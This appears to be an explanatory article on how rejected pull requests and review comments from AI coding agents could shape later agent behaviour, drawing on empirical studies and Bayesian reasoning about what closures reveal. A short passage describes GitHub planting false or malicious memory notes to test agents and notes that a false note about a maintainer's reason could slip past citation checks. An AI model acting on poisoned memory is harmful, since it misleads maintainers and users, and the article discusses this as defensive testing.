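# How rejected AI proposals should feed back into future agent behaviour

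## What happens to a rejected proposal

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a terminal. Much of what agents produce is a proposal, meaning that it takes effect only after a person approves it. A proposal can be a change to a program, a plan, an edit to a document or a comment on someone else's code. People reject many proposals, by closing, declining or undoing them. A rejected proposal often holds information that would help the next agent that takes on similar work, but in most set-ups that agent starts without it. Researchers and companies disagree about where to keep that information and how widely to apply it.

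Most of the evidence comes from software development, because programmers already record their decisions about proposed changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a coding agent as one that pursues a programming goal by acting in a development environment, choosing what to read, what to change and how to check the result. It also reports that many of these agents use feedback to finish the current task but approach the next one exactly as before.

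### Agents, sessions and pull requests

A language model draws on two stores of information. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they hold what the model learned from its training data. Its context window holds the text it is currently working with, which includes the request, the files the agent has opened, the output of commands and the model's own earlier replies. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, compares the window to working memory. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's main models at a million tokens (short fragments of text), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

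A session is one run of an agent. When it ends, the software discards the working context unless something saves part of it. Sessions can be short. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, its coding agent works in a temporary environment, stops within 59 minutes and opens exactly one pull request per task.

A pull request is a proposed change to a code project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, it gives reviewers a description with a comment thread, the successive versions of the change, the results of automated tests, and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, review the change and can comment, approve or request changes. GitHub keeps the conversation in the pull request's timeline. A request for changes leaves the proposal open for its author to revise. Merging makes the change part of the project, and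 closing without merging ends the review without adopting the change. The steps in GitHub's *Closing a pull request* are to find the pull request, click the button below the comment box and, optionally, delete the branch (the separate line of work that held the change), and none requires giving a reason.

Suppose a company's billing module sometimes prints the wrong due date on invoices issued at the end of a month, and someone assigns the bug to an agent. The agent finds the faulty calculation, replaces it with a call to a third-party date library, and adds the library to the project's dependencies. The tests pass, and the agent opens a pull request. Two days later the maintainer closes it.

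### Why the lesson is lost by default

Rejecting a proposal doesn't change the agent's weights. Companies could train the model further on each outcome, but *Memento-Skills* (2026) points to the cost and complexity of doing so continually. Most agents run on what the paper calls "frozen models", whose weights stay fixed after training. Anything such an agent learns on the job has to reach it as text in the context window.

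That text is lost when the session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes the usual design as episodic: the agent receives a task, works, returns a result and resets, losing what it observed and which approaches it abandoned. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that every session begins with a fresh context window. GitHub (2026) said its new memory system was meant to fix interactions that "start from scratch each session".

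A bigger context window would not help much, because it would still start empty, as Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) argue in *STRATUM*. They set fresh agents to diagnose eight real bugs. Agents that inherited notes from an earlier session, written by a different model, identified the file containing the root cause in 21 of 24 trials, while agents that could only search the code did so in 6 of 24. The experiment tested diagnosis, not rejected work, so it shows the value of carrying knowledge over in general, but not how much of that value a rejection would provide.

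If the maintainer gave a reason for the rejection, it stays in the comment thread. GitHub's agent can look it up, since its default settings give it access to past pull requests in the repository where it is working. But an agent that has to parse timestamps in the reporting module next month has no particular reason to search for a closed pull request about invoices. Memory between sessions can also be limited to a single pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) announced this kind of memory, which helps when a reviewer asks for a revision but not when the agent works on a different task after the pull request has closed.

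Products differ in what they remember by default. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that five of them (SWE-agent, OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent and DARS-Agent) kept no memory across tasks, though several of these load instructions that users have written. Five command-line tools meant for everyday use did keep some memory. For instance, Cline and Gemini CLI save learned rules, and Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions. Claude Code also writes notes for itself when a user corrects it.

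Even these tools can miss a rejection that comes after a session ends. Claude Code writes its notes during a session, so if a maintainer closes a pull request two days later, the agent has no correction to record unless someone tells it about the rejection. Copilot Memory, GitHub's store of facts about a project, is a partial exception. It can capture facts from pull requests that closed without merging, but GitHub lets such a fact affect behaviour only if the current code still supports it. This is a sensible guard against treating a rejected design as though the project had adopted it, but it probably works less well for a maintainer's preference that doesn't show in the code.

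As a result, reviewers repeat work. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft in which a reviewer catches an agent disposing of a network connection object that another part of the framework manages, and the agent makes the same mistake in the next session. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) points out that agents may also retry failed fixes when the only record of the failure was in a conversation that has since closed.

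### The steps from rejection to changed behaviour

For a rejection to alter what an agent does later, six things have to happen. In the billing case they look like this.

1. The event. The maintainer closes the pull request, and some system that feeds the agent registers the closure.
2. The inferred reason. A person or a model works out why. The maintainer may have explained; often there is nothing to go on, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, a study of agents' pull requests, found no clear feedback in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026)'s sample for 67.9% of rejections.
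3. The lesson and its scope. Someone turns the reason into guidance for later work ("do not add this library") and settles its scope, meaning the set of situations in which the guidance is warranted.
4. Storage. The lesson goes into a file, a database, the model's weights or the project itself, ideally with its provenance: the record of which event, and which person, it came from.
5. Use in a new task. The lesson reaches the agent at the moment it is choosing how to handle dates, and changes the choice.
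6. Revision or removal. The project later approves the library, or the maintainer explains that the objection was to something else, and someone corrects or deletes the lesson.

One rule from the Microsoft deployment shows what the third and fourth steps can produce. It requires developers to add certain new network clients to a security allowlist. It includes its scope (new internal client registrations), its rationale (preventing failures when the program runs), a date, and a pointer to the review comment that prompted it. An instruction to "be careful with network clients" would have left out almost all of this information.

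Ding and colleagues divide the handling of stored information into ten operations, including observing, writing, retrieving, acting, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. Of the 435 works they classified in their survey, 269 dealt with retrieval and only 27 with rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad record caused. Much more is therefore known about how to get a lesson to an agent than about how to remove it later.

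The fifth step is easy to overestimate. An agent may load a note and do what it would have done anyway. Zhou and colleagues separate two quantities that people tend to run together, the change in behaviour and the gain from it. Let $x$ be a decision the agent faces, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities with which it picks each possible action before and after the lesson. The change in behaviour at $x$ is the total variation distance between them:

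$$\delta(x) = d_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x),\ \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

For a finite list of actions, $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose that when the agent faced a date bug, it used to add a library 60% of the time and use the language's built-in functions 40% of the time. After the lesson, it adds a library 10% of the time and uses the built-in functions 90% of the time. Then $\delta$ is half the sum of 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.5. If the probabilities had not changed, $\delta$ would be zero, even if the agent had loaded the note every time.

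The gain is the average difference in score over the tasks where people mean the lesson to apply:

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[s(\text{new}, q; B) - s(\text{old}, q; B)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a task, $s$ is a measure of success such as whether the maintainer merges the work, and $B$ is a compute budget that is the same for both versions of the agent. $\delta$ can be large even when $\Delta J$ is negative. For example, an agent that stopped touching the billing module altogether would behave very differently, but the invoices would still have the wrong dates.

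### One closure, five possible lessons

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. The closure of the date-library pull request is consistent with at least five lessons, ranging roughly from narrow to broad.

| Lesson | A reason that would warrant it | What the agent could still propose |
|---|---|---|
| Not this library | The library has a licence the company cannot accept | A different date library, in billing or elsewhere |
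| Not in this module | Auditors examine every outside package that billing uses | The same library in the reporting module |
| No new dependencies anywhere | The project keeps its list of outside packages short | A fix that uses built-in date functions |
| Avoid changes to billing | Another team is rewriting the module | New libraries and other changes outside billing |
| Propose less | The maintainer has more agent pull requests than time to read them | Only the few changes most likely to matter |

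The order is rough, and the lessons do not always fit inside one another. An agent that learns "not this library" may still try a rival library in billing, which "not in this module" forbids. If it learns "not in this module" instead, it may put the original library into the reporting code, which "not this library" forbids. Choosing the narrowest lesson is therefore not always safe, because it can permit what the maintainer objected to. Broad lessons have a different drawback. "Propose less" would make a repeat of this rejection less likely under any of the five reasons, but the agent would also withhold useful fixes.

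The agent may also have nothing to learn from a rejection. GitHub's instructions mention closing a pull request because the change is unnecessary or because another branch offers an alternative. If a colleague fixed the due dates the day before, the agent's proposal could still have been good.

### Four places to keep a lesson

There are four competing views on what to do with the closed pull request. The retrieval view is that the system should store the rejected change, along with any explanation, and show it to an agent that faces something similar. The shared-rules view is that people should turn the rejection into a written instruction in a rulebook, a file such as AGENTS.md that every agent on the project loads at the start of a session. The training view is that developers should train the model on rejections so that it becomes less likely to make the unwanted proposal. The fourth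 view is that maintainers should leave the agent as it is and change the project by adding a check or a policy, such as an automated test that fails whenever a pull request introduces an unapproved package.

Zhou and colleagues order the parts of an agent that can be changed by depth: memories and instructions near the surface, then the program that runs the model, then the weights. Deeper changes can affect more decisions but are harder to trace or reverse. By their count, 51 of the 108 methods in the survey mainly change the surface layer (which also includes tools and reusable procedures), 43 the surrounding program and 14 the weights. A new check in the project falls outside this scheme because it changes the software being built, not the agent. It also doesn't rely on the agent following an instruction. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both instruction files and its own notes as context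 and may not follow them. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point.

These approaches can be combined. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as allowing experience to update saved information, weights or both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two kinds of update under one protocol and suggests that training can improve how an agent uses saved experience. The billing project could combine approaches on a small scale by adding an automated check to stop unapproved packages and a line in the rulebook explaining how to request approval, and by keeping the closed pull request as a case for the next agent that has to repair a due date.

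## How much a rejection tells the agent

An agent can learn less from most rejections than it might seem. Depending on the study, between a third and about 70% of rejected agent pull requests close with no visible reason. Many of the others close for reasons mostly unrelated to the code, such as a colleague having already fixed the bug. A system that treats every closure as a judgement on the agent's work will therefore learn many false lessons. Closures with a stated reason are much more informative, and Bayes' rule can help estimate how much more.

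### Why people reject agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub, nearly all between January and July 2025. Researchers sample the pull requests that were closed without merging, read what happened in each one and record the main reason it wasn't merged.

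Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (a rough measure of popularity on GitHub). They dropped those without human comments, and two people independently coded 353 rejections by hand. In 126 of them (35.7%), the agent had clearly failed, as shown by broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication, inactivity or a submission that was only a trial of the tool. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. So only about one rejection in three gave an observer good grounds to think the agent had got something wrong.

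The proportions depend heavily on the agent. Clear failures made up 47.8% of Codex's rejections in this sample but only 24.2% of Devin's, where workflow causes were much more common. Ranking the two agents by their closures alone would partly measure how people use them.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, the source of the 67.9% figure for missing feedback, covers 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from humans. That figure combines the agents' rate of 69.0% with the humans' 62.4%. With only 109 human cases, the gap could easily be chance, so leaving rejections unexplained looks more like a general habit of maintainers than a reaction to agents. The rate was highest for Codex, Copilot and Cursor, at over 80% each. Devin's was 49.5%, but Devin can close its own inactive pull requests and leave a comment such as "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days".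 Such a comment counts as a reason but doesn't tell the agent how to write the code. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections, so its lower rate doesn't mean that people gave it better feedback.

Peralta and colleagues found no reason for 33.1% of rejections, while the second study found none for 69.0%, though both drew on AIDev. Most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as a reason. Peralta and colleagues accepted failed automated checks and the circumstances of the closure as evidence, while the other team looked for an explanation in the review discussion. Filtering explains some of the gap. Peralta and colleagues removed pull requests without human comments, which excluded about 15% of their rejections, presumably including many with no stated reason. But even if none of those had a reason, including them would raise the 33.1% only to about 43%. The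 mix of agents explains almost none of the gap, since reweighting the second study's figures to match the first study's mix still gives about 67%. The second study also included less popular projects, down to 100 stars, where maintainers may explain themselves less.

A system that learns from closed pull requests will find a possible reason for the closure more often if it reads test results as well as comments, but that reason may be wrong. For example, a pull request might have failing tests, but the maintainer might have closed it because they never wanted the feature.

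Duplicates are another large group of rejections. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. In the sample, 38% had closed without meaningful human interaction, 23% duplicated other work, 17% failed builds or tests, and 4% added a feature that the maintainers did not want. Only 19 of the 600 were rejected mainly because the implementation was plainly incorrect. An agent could still learn from a duplicate to search for open pull requests before starting.

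*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) is the study closest to the billing example. It covers only bug fixes, partly because the researchers expected the rejections to have technical grounds more often than product preferences. They read 306 rejected fixes and found no clear reason for 151 of them (49.3%). Another 17.3% closed automatically after inactivity, and in 7.5% the agent had broken down or become unreachable. Failed builds and tests accounted for 6.9%, and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 5.6%. The two labellers initially disagreed on 93 cases, even though they had the discussion, test results and linked material. A model that infers a reason from the same record will face the same ambiguity, usually with nobody checking its answer.

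Two more studies report figures in the same range. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 38.8% of 219 rejections came with no feedback. They compare this with 63.7% in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which studied 92 rejected pull requests from Claude Code and attributed 4.4% of the rejections to technical problems. Reviewers may explain rejections more often when security is at stake, but the two teams may also have classified missing feedback differently.

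| Study | Rejections from agents | Share without a visible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, after removing cases without human comments | 33.1% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 security-related changes | 38.8% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes, excluding Codex | 49.3% |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | 92 from Claude Code | 63.7% |
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | 545, equal numbers from five agents | 69.0% |

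Four of the five studies sampled the same dataset, so they don't independently confirm each other. All five also describe the agents of 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so broken code probably accounts for a smaller share of rejections now. There is less reason to expect that maintainers now say more when they reject a proposal.

### When developers reject an AI reviewer's comments

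Agents also review code, and their reviews provide more evidence about rejection because developers can reply to each comment separately. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, made in 239 projects up to September 2025. Developers had replied to 31,073 of them. Of the comments with replies, developers rejected 17,500 (56.3%), accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest with colleagues. The researchers labelled 297 cases by hand, then used a language model to label the others.

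In 43.3% of the rejected comments, CodeRabbit reported a nonexistent problem. Another 10.0% were outside the purpose of the pull request, and 4.7% were redundant. The remaining 42.0% were technically valid but unwanted, either because they objected to a trade-off the developer had made on purpose (23.7%) or because they conflicted with personal preference (18.3%). In one case CodeRabbit asked for error handling and the developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." That reason stops applying when the prototype phase ends, so a note that recorded only "do not suggest error handling" would be harmful soon afterwards.

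Over the 25 months of data, the share of rejected comments that were invalid fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and the share that were valid but unwanted rose by the same amount. If this trend continues as the tools improve, more of what an agent can learn from a rejection will be about one project or one person's intentions, which general improvements in coding ability would not supply.

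The 56.3% covers only the one in ten CodeRabbit comments that someone answered, so it is not the tool's overall rejection rate. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that 85–87% of those started by an AI reviewer also got no reply. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The paper also examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, and the developer just preferred another implementation or style in 10.2%. In 24.0%, the developer had applied a different fix, which suggests that the AI reviewer had often found a real problem. Counting those cases as failures would teach the reviewer to stop reporting such problems.

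The label "rejected" can be wrong. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex, and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread resolved on GitHub. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 1,056 had replies, and the researchers sorted 470 of these by what the developers wrote. The most common reason for not acting on a comment was an intentional design decision (112 cases), followed by an incorrect suggestion (67). But in 114 of the 470, about a quarter, the developer had accepted the comment without marking the thread resolved. A system that learned only from thread status would have treated these accepted comments as rejected.

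A model might find a pattern across thousands of rejections even if each one holds little information. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict from a comment and the code under review whether the developer would reject the comment. The best reached an F1 score of 76%. (F1 combines the share of predicted rejections that were right with the share of actual rejections that the model caught.) A filter that predicted rejection every time would score about 72% if developers rejected 56.3% of comments, as they did in the full dataset. There seems to be some pattern to learn, but much of the reason for a rejection lies outside the comment and the code.

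### Reading a closure as evidence

A more careful approach is to treat a rejection as evidence about what the reviewer wants, and to ask how strong that evidence is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) develops a general version of this idea for robots that learn from people, modelling any human feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have stated. If someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do.

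The model has three parts. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options open to the person. $\psi$ maps each option to its outcome. $r$ is a reward function, which gives each outcome a score for how much the person wants it. A person who wants $r$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random and carries no information, while at very high values the person almost always picks the best option. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about what the person wants, with $P(r \mid c)$ proportional to $P(c \mid r)\,P(r)$.

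For a pull request, the maintainer's options might be to merge it, ask for changes, close it with a comment or close it without one. If the maintainer closes it, the model supports only the conclusion that the maintainer thought leaving the project alone was better than merging this change at that time. It doesn't establish whether the same change would be welcome elsewhere. The model also depends on identifying the options correctly, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing at unstated options is risky. When a timer closes a pull request after seven quiet days, the maintainer may not have made a choice, in which case the agent can't infer a preference from the closure.

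Take the date library in the billing module, and suppose the agent wants to know whether the project has a standing ban on new dependencies. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. Before the closure, the chance of a ban is 10%. A pull request that adds a library closes with probability 0.95 if there is a ban and 0.37 if there isn't. (The second number is close to the overall share of rejections in Peralta and colleagues' filtered data, 3,620 of 9,799.) Suppose also that the system feeding the agent records only whether a pull request merged or closed, so that every closure reaches the agent as a silent one. Then

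$$P(\text{ban} \mid \text{closed}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.37 \times 0.90} \approx 0.22$$

The chance of a ban has doubled, but there is probably still no ban. An agent that wrote "this project does not accept new dependencies" into its memory at this point would be wrong nearly four times in five.

Suppose the system can read comments, and the maintainer closes the pull request with a comment that cites the ban. This happens with probability 0.60 if there is a ban and 0.02 if there isn't (the maintainer could be misremembering the policy or overstating a mild preference). The same calculation gives 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.018), or about 77%, so the comment raises the estimate much more than the closure alone did.

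A silent closure also can't distinguish between explanations that predict it equally well. If the real rule were "no outside packages in billing", the probability of the pull request being closed would also have been about 0.95. The closure makes both explanations more likely but leaves the odds between them unchanged. To tell them apart, the agent would need a comment or the outcome of a different proposal, such as one to use the same library in the reporting module.

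Comments complicate this estimate. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice to give one kind of feedback rather than another, which they call "meta-choice", is itself evidence. With the numbers above, a maintainer who has a ban closes the pull request without mentioning a ban with probability 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A maintainer who doesn't have one does the same with probability 0.37 − 0.02 = 0.35. The two probabilities are equal, so the chance of a ban stays at 10%. In a project where maintainers usually mention a ban when there is one, a closure that doesn't mention it is therefore no evidence of a ban. The 22% applies only where the system can't see comments or where the maintainers wouldn't have commented whether or not there was a ban.

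### Why three closures are not three pieces of evidence

A system that sees only the status of pull requests can use Bayes' rule to combine several closures, provided each is independent evidence. Suppose three pull requests that add libraries are all closed. The odds of a ban start at 1 to 9, and each closure multiplies them by 0.95/0.37, or about 2.6. After three closures the odds are about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65%.

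The multiplication is valid only if the closures are independent given whether a ban exists, a condition Jeon and colleagues state when they combine several pieces of feedback. In practice it seldom holds. The same maintainer, busy with a release, may have closed everything from agents that week. The three pull requests may also have hit the same inactivity timer, or contained the same bug because the same model wrote them. If one afternoon's clean-up closed all three, the second and third closures add no evidence and the estimate stays at 22%.

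Projects also differ a lot in how they treat agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses a multilevel model, which separates the variation between repositories (the stores that hold each project's code) from the variation within them, and finds that repositories differ more in how they handle agents' pull requests than in how they handle humans'. To include this in the example, suppose that 30% of projects without a ban close 95% of agents' pull requests, and the other 70% close only 12%. The average closure rate is still about 37%, so one closure still gives a 22% probability of a ban. But three closures in a row now raise it to only about 27%, because they mostly indicate that the project is unwelcoming to agents. Before drawing a conclusion about dependencies, the system should check how the project treated agents' pull requests that didn't add any.

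### Acceptance is noisy too

A merge is a less clear signal than it looks, because it can hide a rejection. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests and found visible human help in 56 of them (15.4%). In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer committed changes directly. People often intervened to add missing tests or apply the project's conventions. Another 5.5% of the merged pull requests had too little evidence to judge.

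Suppose the billing maintainer had replaced the library with a built-in date function and then merged the result. GitHub would record a success, even though the maintainer had rejected the agent's choice of library, which is what a later agent most needs to know. A system could catch this by comparing the agent's last version with the merged one. This comparison would matter more for some agents than others, since 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests in the sample had visible human help, compared with 1 of Codex's 167.

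### Asking for a reason

The easiest remedy is to ask for a reason when someone closes a pull request. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that even a brief tag such as "risk", "test" or "design" would help. Jeon and colleagues give a way to estimate the value of asking, which is to choose the kind of feedback expected to reduce uncertainty the most after allowing for the human time it takes. In the billing example, the maintainer's decision is expected to give about 0.10 bits of information about the ban to a system with access only to the pull request's status, and about 0.20 bits to one with access to comments. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

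A one-word tag would capture only some of this benefit. "Design" could refer to a ban on all new dependencies, an objection to this library or a rule about the billing module, so the agent wouldn't know how widely to apply the lesson. It would be better to ask about the specific change, such as "Would you accept this library elsewhere in the project?" Reviewers don't often volunteer that kind of project knowledge. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) checked 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed in the project outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. Farrag's method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher.

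Prompting reviewers when they close a proposal adds work for people who already spend a lot of time on agents' code. Abujadallah and colleagues found that rejected bug fixes drew a median of between one and 4.5 comments depending on the reason for rejection, compared with two for merged fixes, so reviewers were already discussing fixes that were never merged. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations in which people reviewed agents' code ran 11.8% longer than those about human code. A prompt at closure also reaches nobody when a timer closes the proposal, which happens in a good part of the silent cases. Projects could limit the extra work by asking only when the answer would determine whether to save a lesson and how widely to apply it.

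Making the question compulsory could backfire. A reviewer with forty pull requests to close will pick whatever option is nearest, and the system will treat a careless click as an explanation. Suppose reviewers wrongly chose "no new dependencies" in 10% of the cases where there was no ban, rather than 2%. That answer would raise the chance of a ban to only 40%, instead of 77%.

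## The case for storing past cases and retrieving them

A project often has to decide what to do with a rejection before anyone knows the reason for it. Under the retrieval view, the project stores the whole case, and the agent that later retrieves it judges whether it applies.

Storing cases is attractive mainly because nobody has to decide on the day of a rejection how broadly its lesson applies. Writing a rule straight after the date-library closure would mean guessing which of its five possible lessons was right. With a stored case, that decision can wait until an agent has a particular task, when it is often easier to make. For example, an agent working on the reporting module could see that the closure concerned billing, check the library's licence, and ask the maintainer if it still wasn't sure.

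Cases are also more informative together. If a maintainer merges the same library into the reporting module a month later, an agent that sees both cases can probably rule out "not this library" and "no new dependencies anywhere" as reasons for the first closure. If someone had written a ban into the rulebook after that closure, an agent might never have proposed the second change, and the project wouldn't have learned that the library was acceptable in the reporting module.

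In return, the system has to find the right case and the agent has to judge it well, every time.

### How much of a case to keep

One option is to keep the full log of the agent's work. In *MemDev-Bench* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues had Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve older tasks from a code project in date order and then attempt a later one. For the later task, it received either the complete logs of the older runs, condensed notes or extracts from one of five memory systems, or no history. It took about 34% fewer steps with complete logs than with no history, while the condensed notes barely changed the number of steps. The researchers suggest that the notes leave out details that save work, such as which files the agent inspected and which fixes it tried and dropped. On the harder tasks, however, complete logs meant three to six times as much input text, and the agent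 solved slightly fewer of those tasks than it did with the best memory system.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside programming. In simulated shopping, household and app-use tasks, a plain store of past runs did about as well as methods that distil those runs into lessons. It recommends testing any distillation method against the raw logs it summarises.

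Summaries can still help if the original stays attached. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory*, built MemCoder, which turns a project's past commits (saved changes) into records. Each record keeps the original message and code change, and a language model adds keywords, a description of the problem, its root cause and a summary of the solution. To find relevant records, MemCoder searches the keywords and problem descriptions, then uses another model to rank the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 68.4% with no history, 73.0% with raw past commits and 76.4% with the structured records. Adding a module that writes tests and a checklist based on past cases raised this to 77.8%.

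MemCoder learns only from work that people accepted. Its format would also work for rejections, but the root-cause field would often have to stay empty.

### How Copilot saves and checks a note

Copilot Memory keeps short notes instead of whole cases, and attaches evidence to each one. An agent saves a note when it discovers something that is likely to matter in later tasks. In GitHub's example, the review agent sees a pull request that updates a version number in three files at once. The note it saves has four fields:

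- a subject, "API version synchronization"
- the fact that the version must match in the client code, the server and the documentation
- citations giving the file and line number of all three places
- a reason, which is that a mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs

When a session starts, the system loads the repository's most recent notes into the agent's prompt. The design GitHub described in January 2026 didn't search for notes relevant to the task, though GitHub planned to add a search tool. Before applying a note, the agent opens the cited lines on the branch where it is working. If the code contradicts the note, or the lines no longer exist, its instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. If the cited code still supports the note and the note is useful, the agent saves it again, which renews its date. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up old notes,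 but decided that it would be complex and expensive and that agents would still need to check for changes when they read a note.

Only the actions of contributors with write permission can lead to a new note about a repository, so a stranger can't teach the project's agents by opening a pull request. Agents can use the note only in that repository.

GitHub has changed several details since launch. According to its announcement of the public preview, notes expired after 28 days. According to the current documentation, GitHub deletes a note after 28 days without use, and the clock may restart whenever an agent validates and uses it. In March, the feature became the default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In May, GitHub added a switch that lets administrators turn the feature off for a whole repository (*Copilot Memory has more controls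 for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). Since then, the prompt that asks permission to save a note has also shown whether it will be a fact for everyone on the repository or a preference for one user.

Copilot needs code as evidence for a shared fact, whereas a personal preference can cite the user's own words. Suppose the maintainer rejects a proposal because billing must not use outside packages. Copilot could save this as a preference, but it would affect only sessions that the maintainer starts, and Copilot's code reviewer wouldn't use it. To reach everyone, the lesson would have to become a fact that the code supports, such as "billing uses the built-in date functions", which leaves out the maintainer's objection.

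### What GitHub's trials measured

GitHub's biggest concern was that agents would act on outdated, wrong or malicious notes. To test this, it planted notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the notes. It doesn't say how many trials it ran, and checking a citation should catch errors of this kind. A false note about why a maintainer closed a proposal would be harder to detect. For example, a false note saying "This project refuses new dependencies" could cite a short dependency list, which would look consistent with the note.

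Next, GitHub had agents write notes while working on old tasks, then ran its code reviewer on later pull requests. These notes raised precision (the share of the reviewer's comments that were correct) by 3% and recall (the share of known problems it found) by 4%. To simulate a worst case, GitHub included unusually many notes from branches that developers had abandoned or closed without merging.

GitHub ran randomised trials with real users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on merges is fairly large, since memory cut the share of unmerged pull requests from 17% to 10%.

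None of this shows that agents learn from rejections. The trials compared agents with memory to agents without it, and the whole gain could have come from notes about build commands and coding conventions. GitHub treated notes from closed branches as noise that the system had to withstand. To test whether those notes help, it would have to compare memory with and without them. Chen and colleagues similarly counted only merged pull requests as related to a later task in their benchmark and put every unmerged one in the "unrelated" group, so their results can't show a benefit from rejected work either.

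### Adding failures to the store

*REASONINGBANK* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured what learning from failures adds. After each task, a language model reads the log and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. It then writes several memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. Items from successes describe strategies that worked, while items from failures describe mistakes to avoid. When a new task arrives, the system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the past tasks with the closest embeddings and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

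The researchers tested whether remembering failures helps an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash complete the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites. The agent completed 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with memory items from successes only, and 49.7% with items from failures as well. Adding failures gained about six tasks out of 187, which is weak evidence on its own. Adding them to two older memory methods raised Synapse's completion rate from 40.6% to 41.7% but lowered AWM's from 44.4% to 42.2%. Both methods were designed to store successful runs, so how a system processes failures probably matters as much as whether it keeps them.

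On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the share of issues resolved from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't separate the contribution of failures from that of successes.

The model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. This is encouraging because closures often have nothing to do with the quality of the work. But the simulated errors were random, while errors in interpreting rejections are often systematic, for instance when an inactivity timer closes every pull request from one agent. Also, a failure in all of these experiments was a task that the agent didn't complete, not finished work that a person rejected.

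### Giving a reviewer the team's old discussions

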